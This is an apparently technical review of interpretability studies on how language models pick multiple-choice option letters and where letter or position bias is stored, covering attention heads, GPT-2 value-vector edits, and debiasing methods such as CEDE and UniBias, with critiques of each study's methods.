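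The decision heads also affect answers when the prompt contains no persuasion. BBQ, a test set built to measure social stereotypes, contains questions that have no clear answer until the text adds a further detail. Sun and colleagues copied head outputs from prompts with the detail into prompts without it. Copying the output of head 17.24 alone switched 44.6% of answers to the one the detail supported, the largest effect of any of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3 8B. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest head switched only 6.0%, so a single head doesn't have this much control in every model. Head 17.24 is not among the four best select-and-copy heads of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, although those are in the same few layers. Several neighbouring heads probably contribute, and different methods pick out different ones.

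### Finding the matching label

Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the right option and copy its letter into the output. One of them, head 40.62, had the largest direct effect of any part of the model. A label's vector cannot contain information about the text after it, so the head's query at the last token has to specify which label to find. The content gatherers help supply that information.

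The description could be "B" or "second in the list". To find out, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many prompts and a remainder, written here as $\bar{q}$ and $\delta_q$ for the query and $\bar{k}$ and $\delta_k$ for the key:

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q} \cdot \bar{k} + \delta_q \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k$$

Only the last term distinguished the right label from the others. Three dimensions of these remainders were enough to reproduce the heads' effect. In those three dimensions, the keys of the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer pointed towards the matching corner, though less cleanly.

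The researchers guessed that each corner stood for a place in the list and tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no real difference. When the labels were random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which was based on the probability of the right letter. The keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

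So the description seems to combine "second in the list" with something specific to the letter B. Lieberum and colleagues also suggest that it might represent only a place in the list but work less well with unfamiliar labels, because Chinchilla had seen far more lists labelled A to D than randomly labelled ones. This place is the label's order in the list rather than a distance in tokens, since copying the heads' attention still worked when the paired prompts had different lengths and their labels stood at different token positions.

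In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) separated place from letter more directly. Suppose one prompt has its right answer second among A, B, C and D, and another has it fourth among K, R, T and W. Copying only the place from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer D, the fourth letter in the first prompt's list. Copying only the letter should make it answer W. Mueller and colleagues searched the model's vectors for directions that would produce each result on ARC-Easy. At the best layer, Llama-3.1-8B gave the predicted answer in 84% of cases when the place was copied and 99% when the letter was. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gave it in 88% and 94%.

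These figures support the idea that the model first works out a position and then looks up the letter there. They may overstate how neatly it does so, because the method trained the directions to give the predicted answers and the researchers used only questions the model got right. Wong and colleagues reached the same conclusion with probes trained on ordinary prompts. When they shuffled the letters, the probes at the line break after the last option still identified the winning option's position in the middle layers, but not its letter. At "Answer: (", the probes in the late layers identified the letter but no longer the position. However, copying what the probes read at that line break barely affected the answer, while copying it at the final token had a large effect. The probes may therefore first find the position in a form, or at a token, that the model does not use.

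Some of the same experiments suggest that the letter doesn't always come from the label token. In one, Wong and colleagues swapped the labels of two options, then copied the whole vectors at the options' line breaks from the original prompt, matching the options by their text. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this fully restored the logit of the original letter, even though the right option now had a different label. The line break must have carried enough information to produce the letter. Other whole-vector copies in the same experiment gave less consistent results, but a search for label bias limited to label tokens could evidently miss part of it.

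### Raising the letter's logit

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* patched the last token's vector between prompts that had the right option at different letters, one layer at a time through the 32 layers of Olmo 7B Instruct. The answer switched decisively at layer 24, where a single attention head was responsible. The logit lens showed the right letter pulling ahead only later, mainly at layers 26 and 29. The lens placed the decision at least two layers too late, which is a further reason to doubt Aravindan and Kejriwal's use of it to find the layer where a model decides.

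In the later layers, between one and four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable effect on the letters, and some worked mainly for particular letters. The feed-forward layers raised all four letters by about the same amount, so they helped make the answer a letter but did not help choose which one. In Chinchilla, by contrast, most of the 13 feed-forward layers with large direct effects strongly raised one or two letters when those were right, but did little for the others or even lowered them. Other feed-forward layers in Chinchilla worked at the label tokens, mostly after layer 15. They strengthened the signal identifying each letter so that the correct letter heads could copy it clearly, and did so equally whichever option was right.

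Chinchilla also has heads that would look biased in isolation. Lieberum and colleagues describe single letter heads, which attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the right answer is, and uniform heads, which attend about equally to all four. Neither kind can identify the right answer alone. A single letter head for "A" might be a source of label bias, or other heads might balance it so that the group works properly. Its attention pattern can't show which is true, but ablating the head on questions where A is wrong could.

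Unusual labels add another stage. With Q, Z, R and X as labels, Olmo 7B Instruct at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, though the prompt didn't use them as labels, then switched abruptly to the correct symbol at layer 29. Qwen2.5-1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the probability Olmo gave to A to D stayed negligible. When the researchers copied vectors from a prompt with letters into one with numbers, keeping the correct option in the same position, layer 29 again mattered most. They suggest that Olmo's layer 24 may handle the answer's position and layer 29 its symbol.

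The early letters could be what the model expects after this kind of prompt, or the model could be using "A" as an internal code for "first". The second possibility would complicate the tests that separate label bias from position bias. If Q labelled the first option, an internal preference for "A" would turn into a preference for Q, which would look like position bias in the model's answers.

An early preference for one letter can also disappear before the model answers. With ordinary labels, Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured A fairly strongly at layer 20, possibly because A is such a common token, but from layer 22 onwards it treated the four letters much alike. These results come from questions the model got right, so they do not show whether the early preference determines its answer to some of the questions it got wrong.

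### Where order enters

The first option differs from the others as soon as the model reads it, because the model has not yet seen any other options. When Wong and colleagues plotted the vectors at the label tokens, the first label stood apart from the rest in both of their models. They suggest that the model may not yet register a place in the list when it has seen only one item.

Later labels also carry information about earlier options. In the middle layers, the vector at "C" differed depending on whether option B was right. Lieberum and colleagues describe how a head could use this information to find the answer by elimination. It would ignore every label after the right option and, among the remaining labels, attend most to the one with the most wrong options before it. If C is right, the head ignores D and prefers C to A and B. They think head 30.45 in Chinchilla may do something like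 this. If the signal marking the right option were too weak, such a head would attend more to labels near the end of the list, because D would appear to have the most wrong options before it.

The order of the options can also affect attention through rotary encoding, which makes the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between them. The query-key score leaves out rotary encoding, so a head could give the right option the highest score and still attend more to another one. The effect seems to be small for the decision heads, since Sun and colleagues found that removing rotary encoding left most of these heads' attention pattern intact.

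Models differ in how they represent a label's position. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, the vectors at the labels in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still grouped mainly by position in the list. In Qwen3-8B the pattern changed considerably, which suggests that Qwen mixes position in the list with position in the alphabet. A bias in this representation would probably stay with the list position in Llama when the letters move, but in Qwen it could follow the position, the letter or both.

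## Finding letter preferences stored in the feed-forward layers

Much of the evidence on how models produce the right letter comes from questions they answer correctly, which leaves their biased answers unexplained. Li and Gao instead studied questions that the four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, wrongly answered "A". In each model they found value vectors in late feed-forward layers that promote "A". Rewriting a single vector brought accuracy close to 100% in three of the four models. The vectors are reasonable evidence that GPT-2 stores a preference for "A", but the accuracy figures are much weaker evidence that rewriting a vector corrects it, because the rewriting probably used the answer key.

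### How often GPT-2 answers "A"

Two of the five test sets were ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and a third had logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Li and Gao made the other two from tasks that GPT-2 models do well in ordinary prose, which are working out which of two people received something and completing a date so that a war ends after it begins. They turned both into multiple-choice questions with a wrong option at A. They also left out every question in the other sets whose answer was A, so "A" was always a mistake. The models gave it this often:

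| Test set (options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it (2) | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Logic puzzles (3) | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Later year (4) | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

The bias does not rise or fall steadily with model size. It also appears even without meaningful content. When Li and Gao filled the same layout with random words, GPT-2 Small answered "A" 65% of the time and GPT-2 XL did so every time.

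GPT-2 Small was far from answering one of the logic puzzles as a multiple-choice question. Its most likely next tokens were "A" at 17%, "The" at 9%, "On" at 3% and "I" at 3%. The correct letter, B, got less than 1% and ranked around twentieth. All four of the leading tokens could start a sentence. GPT-2 uses the same token for a capital "A" after a space whether it is an option letter or an article, so the token's probability does not show which one the model is predicting.

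Li and Gao call the effect a positional bias, but A was the first option in every prompt, so their counts cannot show whether the models favour the letter A or the first position. The better evidence that the letter matters comes from the models' internals.

### From a layer to a single vector

The search starts with whole layers. For each feed-forward layer, Li and Gao took its output $m^{\ell}$ at the last token and used the logit lens to compare the wrong letter with the right one:

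$$\Delta^{\ell} = w_{A} \cdot \sigma(m^{\ell}) - w_{c} \cdot \sigma(m^{\ell})$$

$w_A$ and $w_c$ are the final matrix's rows for "A" and for the correct letter, and $\sigma$ is the model's final rescaling. A large positive $\Delta^{\ell}$ means that the layer's output favours "A" over the correct letter. Counting from zero, the layers that stood out were 9 of 12 in Small, 20 of 24 in Medium, 34 of 36 in Large, and 37, 38 and 44 of 48 in XL. The last one or two layers of each model favoured the correct letter over "A", but not by enough to cancel the earlier layers' preference for "A". The preference in these last layers may not reflect knowledge of the answer, because "A" was never correct and a layer that lowered the score of "A" on every prompt would give the same result.

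The next step goes inside those layers, to the value vectors. Li and Gao ranked them by the size of their contribution, $|k|\,\lVert v \rVert$ (the vector's length times the absolute value of its coefficient), and took the ten largest. They kept those whose lens score for "A" was more than 4 above the score for the correct letter. Finally, they multiplied each surviving vector by the final matrix to see which tokens it promotes most:

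| Model | Layer, vector | How often the search found it | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9, 1853 | 100% | The, This, A, There, It |
| Medium | 20, 3713 | 79.3% | a, an, another, something, A |
| Large | 34, 1541 | 100% | A, An, Aires, Ae, Aim |
| XL | 44, 4967 | 98.0% | A, a, AIN, acebook, An |
| XL | 38, 4191 | 100% | a, an, of, and, in |

Vector 1541 in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large is the clearest case of a stored letter preference. Nearly all its top tokens begin with a capital A, including fragments of names, so it seems to represent the letter more than the article "A". The top tokens of the vector in GPT-2 Small look like ways to begin a sentence, and the vector in GPT-2 Medium mostly promotes articles and similar words. All of these vectors would raise the score of option A, but only some seem to be specific to the letter.

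Some vectors that the search found less often are harder to explain as letter preferences. One in Medium promotes "first", "First", "1" and "begin", which might be a source of position bias. One in XL promotes capital letters in general, with A at the top. Two in Large promote fragments with no obvious connection to A, such as "romeda" and "interstitial".

The threshold of 4 is also easier to meet than it looks. The rescaling $\sigma$ brings any vector to a standard size, so a value vector gets nearly the same lens score whether its coefficient is 0.1 or 10. Ranking the vectors by size first partly corrects for this, but neither step measures how many logits a vector adds to "A" in the model's actual answer. The measure that Lieberum and colleagues used in Chinchilla avoids this problem because it divides every component's output by the same factor. Li and Gao do not report a more direct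 test, which would be to set the vector to zero and count how often the model still answers "A".

Leaving out questions whose answer is A creates another problem for the search, because a vector that promotes "A" then looks harmful on every question. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses a control that would help. It makes three versions of each question with the options shuffled, and looks for neurons that consistently help or consistently hurt the correct answer. A vector that promotes "A" would help in the versions with the correct option at A and hurt in the others, so a search for letter preferences should look for vectors whose effect depends on the letter of the correct option.

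### Swapping the attention weights

Li and Gao applied the same lens to attention heads and picked out two in each model, including 8.1 and 10.8 in Small and 18.12 in Medium. In an example from Small, both of its heads attended more from the last token to the label "A" than to the correct label "B". To correct such a head, they swapped its attention to the two labels. If $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_c$ are the attention weights on "A" and on the correct label, and $u_A$ and $u_c$ are what the head copies from each, then the swap changes this part of the head's output as follows:

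$$\alpha_A u_A + \alpha_c u_c \;\longrightarrow\; \alpha_c u_A + \alpha_A u_c$$

The paper's formula instead swaps the two products, $\alpha_A u_A$ and $\alpha_c u_c$. Swapping two terms of a sum doesn't change the sum, and the surrounding text describes a swap of weights, so the formula is probably a mistake.

The swap worked well only for head 18.12 on the two-option "who received it" questions, where GPT-2 Medium got 92% right. With the same head changed, the model got 24% of ARC-Challenge and 2% of CommonsenseQA right. Swaps in the other seven heads almost never corrected a wrong answer, even though the swap uses the position of the correct label. Li and Gao conclude that feed-forward layers matter more than attention heads for this bias.

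The comparison cannot establish that conclusion. Each swap changes one head, while the lens flagged dozens of heads in every model. In Small, head 5.0 favoured "A" by more than the threshold on every prompt and head 6.9 did so on 99.6%, about as often as feed-forward layer 9. A swap can also only redistribute a head's existing attention, whereas the edit to the value vectors can add as much of the correct letter as the researcher chooses.

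### Rewriting the value vector

The edit subtracts the final matrix's row for "A" from the chosen value vector and adds a multiple of another letter's row:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \lambda_1 w_A + \lambda_2 w_c$$

Li and Gao set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 8, so the edit adds far more of the correct letter than it removes of "A". Ignoring later layers and the final rescaling, it raises the correct letter's score relative to that of "A" by

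$$k\left[\lambda_2\,(w_c - w_A)\cdot w_c + \lambda_1\,(w_A - w_c)\cdot w_A\right]$$

If the two rows have the same length, the two dot products are equal, and eight ninths of the change comes from adding the correct letter.

After Li and Gao edited one vector, GPT-2 Small scored 100% on all five test sets, and GPT-2 Large scored between 96.7% and 100%. GPT-2 Medium's scores ranged from 26.9% on CommonsenseQA to 99.4% on "who received it". Accuracy before the edit was always zero, because they had kept only questions that the model got wrong by answering "A". A model that stopped answering "A" and guessed among the other three letters would score about 33% on ARC-Challenge.

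They then repeated the experiment with smaller values of $\lambda_2$, still subtracting the same amount of "A". Accuracy on ARC-Challenge changed like this:

| Edited vector | $\lambda_2 = 8$ | $\lambda_2 = 6$ | $\lambda_2 = 4$ | $\lambda_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 9, 1853 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 63.9% | 1.3% |
| Small 9, 788 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 15.5% |
| Large 34, 1541 | 96.7% | 93.1% | 80.7% | 37.5% |
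| XL 38, 4191 | 97.4% | 95.1% | 75.5% | 28.9% |

In Small, subtracting "A" therefore does very little by itself. Editing vector 788 works better than editing vector 1853, even though the search flagged vector 788 only half as often and its top tokens are words like "and", "in" and "to". This is probably because vector 788 has a large coefficient at the last token, so anything written into it strongly affects the output. Its original preference for "A" seems to matter less.

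### Whether the edit used the answer key

An edited value vector is the same for every question. Its coefficient can change how much the added letter counts, but cannot change the letter from B to C. In the "later year" set, B, C and D are each correct a third of the time. If the edit always added B, the model could get the other two thirds right only if its knowledge of the answer outweighed the added B. GPT-2 Small scored 100% on this set and on ARC-Challenge, whose answers are also spread over B, C and D.

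These scores suggest that Li and Gao added the correct letter separately for each question. The alternative, that GPT-2 Small could already answer every one of these science questions and a single vector was masking the answers, is very hard to believe. When Li and Gao partly reduced the bias by giving the unedited model one or two worked examples, its average accuracy over the five sets was only about 47%.

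The formula supports the second explanation, because it has "B/C/D/E" in place of $w_c$, and the paper uses "B/C/D/E" throughout to mean the correct letter. The tokens promoted by the edited vectors are also consistent with adding a single letter. In Small, the top three are forms of "B", including a lower-case "b", followed by "C" and "D". Adding all the letters equally would not obviously put "b" ahead of "C".

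However, the published 2025 version describes testing the edited models on a held-out tenth of the questions "without accessing the gold labels", a phrase missing from the earlier version. GPT-2 Small scored 100% on those questions too. But the paper never explains which letter the edit adds to a held-out question. A new footnote explains only how to look up the row for a letter such as B. The counts are also inconsistent, because the paper lists three held-out logic puzzles for GPT-2 XL but gives an accuracy of 23.1% for one of the model's edited vectors, which is impossible with three questions. Anyone reusing the method would need to check how the released code chooses the letter.

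If the answer key was used to make the edit, the result still shows that one value vector can control which letter GPT-2 produces, but not that the bias was overriding a choice based on content, or that the edit restored such a choice. The "who received it" set cannot settle this, because its answer was always B and a model that always answered B would score 100%. No set tested whether an edited model could still answer "A" when "A" was right.

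The side effects are fairly small, but noticeable given how few vectors were changed. On the original prose tasks, the edited models scored 79% to 91% at naming the right person and 96% to 99% at completing the year. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by 5% to 9%, meaning the models predicted the next word somewhat less well. A standard score for news summaries fell by 7% to 10%. Ordinary text has no correct option letter, and Li and Gao do not state which letter the edit added for these tests, so these side effects may come from a different edit than the one that produced the high accuracies.

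### What carries over to later models

Later models still have value vectors. Llama and Qwen models use a "gated" feed-forward layer, which computes the coefficients in a more complicated way but adds up the vectors as before. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical question answering, treats these vectors as the neurons to test in gated models, and its method avoids adding an answer. It replaces every number in a vector with the vector's average absolute value and keeps only the plus and minus signs:

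$$\hat{v}_i = \text{sign}(v_i) \times \text{mean}(|v|)$$

This removes the fine detail of the vector while keeping its overall scale. The researchers then measure the gap between the correct letter's logit and the highest logit among the wrong letters. They need the answer key only for this measurement, not to change the vector. The same procedure would have been a better test of GPT-2's vectors.

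A single neuron can also strongly affect arbitrary choices in recent models. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) asked Qwen3 models for a number from 1 to 40, with any number acceptable. On wordings that had not been used to choose the neuron, setting one feed-forward neuron to zero raised the share of answers that were 17 from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B and from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B. A hundred random neurons with value vectors of similar size raised the share by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is cleaner evidence than the GPT-2 edit because it has a random control and no correct answer that could influence the result. However, removing the neuron created a preference here, so the neuron must normally suppress 17, directly or through later layers. An even spread of choices may therefore depend on vectors that push in opposite directions, and deleting one of them could make a bias worse.

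The evidence for option letters is more mixed. *UniBias* (2024) found biased feed-forward vectors and attention heads in Llama-2 models, but in Olmo 7B Instruct, the later feed-forward layers raised all four letters about equally on questions the model got right. Letter preferences may also be weaker in recent models. *RBCorr* (2026) reports fairly even choices among four options in the recent models it tested, and more even choices in larger and instruction-tuned versions. The same models had strong preferences in other formats, though. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, they generally favoured option "1", and Llama-3.1-8B never answered "2".

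Even a perfect correction for letter preference might leave many answers unstable. Ok and colleagues separately examined how often a model's choice changes when the options are reordered and which letters the changing answers favour. Dividing out the letter preference with PriDe reduced the preference among changing answers, but the choices changed almost as often as before. A fixed bias towards "A" in a feed-forward layer would mainly affect which letters are favoured, so removing it could make a model's letters look balanced without making its choices much more consistent.

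### Stored preferences and the frequency of "A"

An older explanation attributes the bias to the training text, where "A" is a very common word. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) suggested this after finding 13 models that always gave the same answer. When the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of these models still answered "A" regardless of its content, but "A" was also still the first option, so they may have favoured the position rather than the letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, which replaced the label "B" with "I", is better evidence that word frequency contributes to the bias, at least in small models.

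The frequency explanation, which concerns why training would produce a preference for "A", is compatible with the network storing that preference in value vectors. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) links the two. It found "token frequency neurons" in several models, including GPT-2 Small, that move the model's output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. The output also tended to be closer to those frequencies when the model was less confident. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which a direction in the model's final vector encodes how common each token is.

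GPT-2 Small's answer to the logic puzzle fits this account well. The model had little information about the answer and gave most weight to words that commonly start sentences. Vector 1853 promotes the same sort of words, so it may store likely openings in general and favour option A only by accident. Vector 1541 in GPT-2 Large fits less well, because it promotes tokens like "Aires" and "Aim", which are not especially common. Researchers could test this account by checking whether the vectors that favour "A" also promote other frequent tokens in proportion to their frequency.

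Letter frequency in text does not explain every letter preference. It would predict a lean towards "A", but *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* found that some models avoid "D". *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared different models' mistakes and found a pattern that follows the correct letter. A model's place in that pattern depended on how often it answered "D". "A" may be more common than "D" in text, but that alone would not explain why models trained on broadly similar text differ in how often they choose "D".

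Later training can also change the preference. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, then tested them on ten-option questions with correct answers spread evenly from A to J. After training on two-option questions, both models chose A and B too often. After training on ten-option questions, their choices were close to even. The original models fell between the two. The frequency of "A" in each model's original training text did not change, so the options seen in later training must also matter. Comparing the value vectors before and after this training would show whether it rewrites the stored preferences or mainly changes the coefficients that activate them.

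## Finding attention heads that carry the bias

Li and Gao concluded that feed-forward layers matter more than attention heads for GPT-2's bias towards "A". In Llama-2-7B, a larger and later model, the heads seem to matter more. Researchers have named particular heads as sources of bias in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, but they define a biased head in different ways, and some of these heads probably do useful work, such as copying the right letter.

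### Changing only the option symbols

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) asked models the same questions with four sets of labels: A to D, i to iv, 1 to 4, and x1 to x4. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B got 39.1% right with x1 to x4 but only 25.5% with i to iv, about the same as guessing. On the middle-school part of RACE, a reading-comprehension test, Mistral-7B got 80.4% with letters and 54.5% with Roman numerals. The MMLU accuracy of Llama-2-70B, the largest model, changed by only 2.3 points between sets.

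Yang and colleagues call this difference in accuracy between sets of symbols "option symbol bias". Label bias is a preference for one symbol within a set. The two may be related, since a model that cannot link "ii" to the text beside it might choose "i" every time. But it might also spread its choices evenly, which would be a problem with symbol binding without label bias. Either pattern would give about 25% accuracy, and the study reports only accuracy, not how often the models chose each symbol.

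To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in their symbols. They left out x1 to x4, because each of those labels takes two tokens and would shift the rest of the prompt. For each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads, they replaced its output on a reference prompt with its output on the other prompt, held the other heads fixed, and calculated a causal effect:

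$$e = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{reference}}}{z_{\text{reference}} - z_{\text{changed}}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of the reference prompt's correct symbol. As an invented example, suppose that symbol is "B", with a logit of 20 on the reference prompt and 10 on the prompt with Roman numerals. If patching one head lowers the logit to 19.5, the effect is −0.5/10, or −0.05. A head that accounted for the whole difference would score −1. The researchers averaged the effects over many prompt pairs and treated heads below −0.04 as key.

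Only a small fraction of heads passed, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25 of 32. The pattern was similar in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The two strongest in Llama-2-7B were heads 18.31 and 24.29. Both attend mainly to the option labels, apart from line breaks and the token that opens every prompt. At the last token, 18.31 attends most to the label the model then chooses. Two heads with much smaller effects, 12.26 and 29.15, spread their attention over the text of the question and the options. Yang and colleagues conclude that the key heads search for a plausible next symbol and rely too heavily on the symbols themselves. They attribute this to training on next-token prediction.

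### Reading a symbol is not a bias

A head's attention to the option labels is weak evidence that it carries the bias, because Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads also attend to the labels. Head 18.31 looks very much like one of those heads.

Path patching on these prompts has the same weakness. When the labels change from letters to numerals, every head that copies labels produces a different output, whether or not it normally copies the right one. The method may even be more likely to pick out unbiased heads. Suppose one head always adds 1.0 to the logit of the right letter, and another always adds 1.0 to the logit of A. Changing the labels removes the first head's contribution to the right letter's logit on every question, but removes the second head's only when A is right, which is a quarter of the time. If the two prompts' logits always differ by 10, the average effects are −0.10 for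 the accurate head and −0.025 for the biased one. A cutoff of −0.04 would therefore pick out only the accurate head.

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) raises a similar objection to searches for heads that carry social bias. When two prompts differ only in one word, such as the name of a group, we can't tell from a head's score whether the head is reacting to the bias or to the word.

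A better control would keep the symbols fixed and move the right answer from letter to letter. Let $c(x \mid y)$ be the amount a head adds to the logit of letter $x$ when the right answer is $y$, measured relative to its average over the four letters. Two averages then separate the possibilities:

$$\text{fixed preference for } x = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{y} c(x \mid y), \qquad \text{support for the right letter} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{y} c(y \mid y)$$

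In the example, the accurate head has no fixed preference and a support of 0.75, while the biased head has a fixed preference of 0.75 for A and a support of zero. Real heads may have some of both. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* found heads in Olmo that work mainly for particular letters. A head that raises "A" only when A is right would show a small fixed preference for A, which similar heads for the other letters could cancel out. Researchers would need to add up the fixed preferences over all heads before attributing the bias to any one of them. They would also need to shuffle the labels to distinguish a preference for A from a preference for the first position.

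Ablation needs a comparable control task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tests claims about what attention heads do, scores a head by the damage its removal does to one task minus the largest damage it does to any other. In a search for biased heads, the control could be repeating the label of a named option. Removing a head that handles option labels in general would damage both tasks, so that head would get a low score.

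Accuracy may also differ between symbol sets because the model copies some labels less well than others. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, looked for heads in Qwen2.5-VL that clearly attend to one label more than the rest. For each symbol set, it selected the ten heads with the largest average gap in attention between the most attended label and the second most attended. Four heads were in the top ten for every set, but the size of their gap changed with the symbols. A model with such heads could lose accuracy on unusual labels without preferring any one of them.

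### Removing the heads and strengthening them

The best evidence about what the heads in Llama-2-7B do comes from changing them. Yang and colleagues took the 32 heads with the largest effects and replaced their outputs with zeros, with their averages, or with the output of a correction called CEDE (causal effect driven debiasing). The table shows accuracy on MMLU in percent, with the mean over the four symbol sets and the gap between the best and worst set:

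| Change to the 32 heads | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 25.5 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 13.6 |
| Zero ablation | 34.5 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 6.3 |
| Mean ablation | 33.5 | 27.9 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 34.0 | 9.7 |
| CEDE | 38.1 | 35.9 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 3.7 |

Zero ablation cut the gap by more than half, partly by lowering accuracy with the better symbol sets. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points with A to D and by 3.1 with x1 to x4, while it rose by 7.0 with i to iv. The same heads seem to help the model answer with familiar labels and hurt its accuracy with Roman numerals. Both effects are fairly small, since removing all 32 heads changed mean accuracy by less than one point. On the high-school part of RACE, zero ablation raised accuracy with all four symbol sets.

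CEDE assumes that a head's output $v$ on any question is the sum of a bias vector and an answer vector. It also assumes that the answer vectors average out to zero over many questions, because the right answers differ, while the bias vector does not. The head's average output $\bar{v}$ is then its average bias vector, and $v - \bar{v}$ is roughly its answer vector. The researchers estimated $\bar{v}$ from 1,000 MMLU and RACE questions with all four symbol sets, and then changed each head's output to

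$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \alpha\,\hat{e}\,(v - \bar{v}) = \bar{v} + (1 + \alpha\,\hat{e})(v - \bar{v})$$

where $\alpha$ is 20 and $\hat{e}$ is a weight based on the head's causal effect. The right-hand form makes clear that CEDE does not remove the supposed bias vector. It leaves $\bar{v}$ as it was and enlarges everything else. The weights average exactly 1 over the 32 heads, so the answer vector grows about 21-fold on average.

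The MMLU results fit this picture fairly well. With A to D, mean ablation, which keeps only the supposed bias, does worst, and zero ablation, which removes both parts, does slightly better. The unchanged model does better than either, and CEDE does best. With i to iv, zero ablation also beats mean ablation, and CEDE beats both. However, mean ablation raised accuracy with i to iv by 2.4 points, when it should not have helped. But the average also covers prompts with other symbols, which would dilute any bias specific to Roman numerals.

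However, CEDE's success weakens the claim that these heads cause problems by relying too much on symbols. CEDE makes the heads' question-by-question output much stronger, and accuracy on MMLU rises with every symbol set. If the heads mainly copy labels, the simplest explanation is that they usually copied the right one but too weakly.

The assumption that answer vectors average to zero is also doubtful. They may all share a component that makes the next token an option symbol. That component would survive the averaging and count as bias, although the model needs it. Bias can also be mistaken for part of the answer vector. If a head favours "i" only when the labels are Roman numerals, averaging over four symbol sets removes most of that preference from $\bar{v}$. The removed part stays in the supposed answer vector, and CEDE enlarges it.

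CEDE's results on RACE are less impressive. On the middle-school part, it left a gap of 11.9 points between symbol sets, compared with 23.5 in the unchanged model and 10.9 after zero ablation. On the high-school part, its mean accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 37.0% after zero ablation. The researchers also varied $\alpha$ on the middle-school questions with Roman numerals, where CEDE helped most. At $\alpha = 100$, the model produced noise instead of option symbols.

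Weighting by causal effect seems to matter somewhat, since mean accuracy on MMLU was 37.9% with it and 36.3% without it. This is slightly puzzling because the published formula turns effects into weights with a softmax, which makes the weights nearly equal if the effects are small fractions. Removing the weighting may also have changed the overall strength of the correction.

None of these tests compares the 32 heads with 32 random ones. Tulchinskii and colleagues did use such a control in Llama-3.1-8B, where they compared removing the select-and-copy heads with removing each of five random sets of the same size. In two models with further training, an instruction-tuned Llama and a DeepSeek model, removing random heads sometimes did about as much damage as removing the selected ones.

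A single random set of heads may not be enough as a comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, Alam replaced the set of heads blamed for social bias with each of ten random sets from the same layers. The share of answers counted as unfair was 76% in the unchanged model and ranged from 64% to 100% across the usable random sets. Removing one selected set of heads from Llama-3.1-8B appeared to reduce unfair answers by 12.7 points, but 31% of the model's outputs could no longer be classified. The usual multiple-choice scoring would hide such damage because it picks whichever of the four symbols scores highest, so it always produces an answer.

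A model can score the same with two symbol sets while getting different questions right, so a smaller accuracy gap between the sets doesn't show that its individual choices are more stable.

### Heads with a fixed preference

*UniBias* comes closer to the control that the path-patching study lacks, because it looks for parts whose preference stays the same from question to question. It uses the logit lens on each head's output at the last token, and on each value vector in the feed-forward layers, to find how much they promote each label. A part counts as biased if it meets three criteria:

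- **Relatedness:** the lens scores of all the labels add up to more than a threshold, so the part has something to do with choosing a label.
- **Bias:** the scores are uneven, so the part favours some labels over others.
- **Low variance:** the part contributes nearly the same thing on questions with different right answers.

The low-variance test uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a value vector, the researchers apply it to the coefficient that the layer computes on each question. For a head, they apply it to the lens score of each label and take a weighted sum. An accurate copying head would fail this test because its output changes with the correct letter.

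The published formula for the bias criterion sums each label's difference from the average label score. That sum is always zero, so the researchers must have used absolute values or something similar. The criteria can also miss biased heads. If its threshold is positive, the relatedness test excludes a head that works mainly by lowering the score of "D". A head with both a fixed preference and a useful answer signal could fail the low-variance test, and the ablations by Yang and colleagues suggest that such heads exist.

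In Llama-2-7B, *UniBias* found a head that consistently favoured the first option on ARC questions, whichever option was right, even when the researchers reordered the options. It also found that the value vectors together favoured the letter "A". On an ordinary prompt, where A labels the first option, both biases push the model towards A. But if the letters stayed in their usual order during the reordering test, the head may also have favoured the letter rather than the position.

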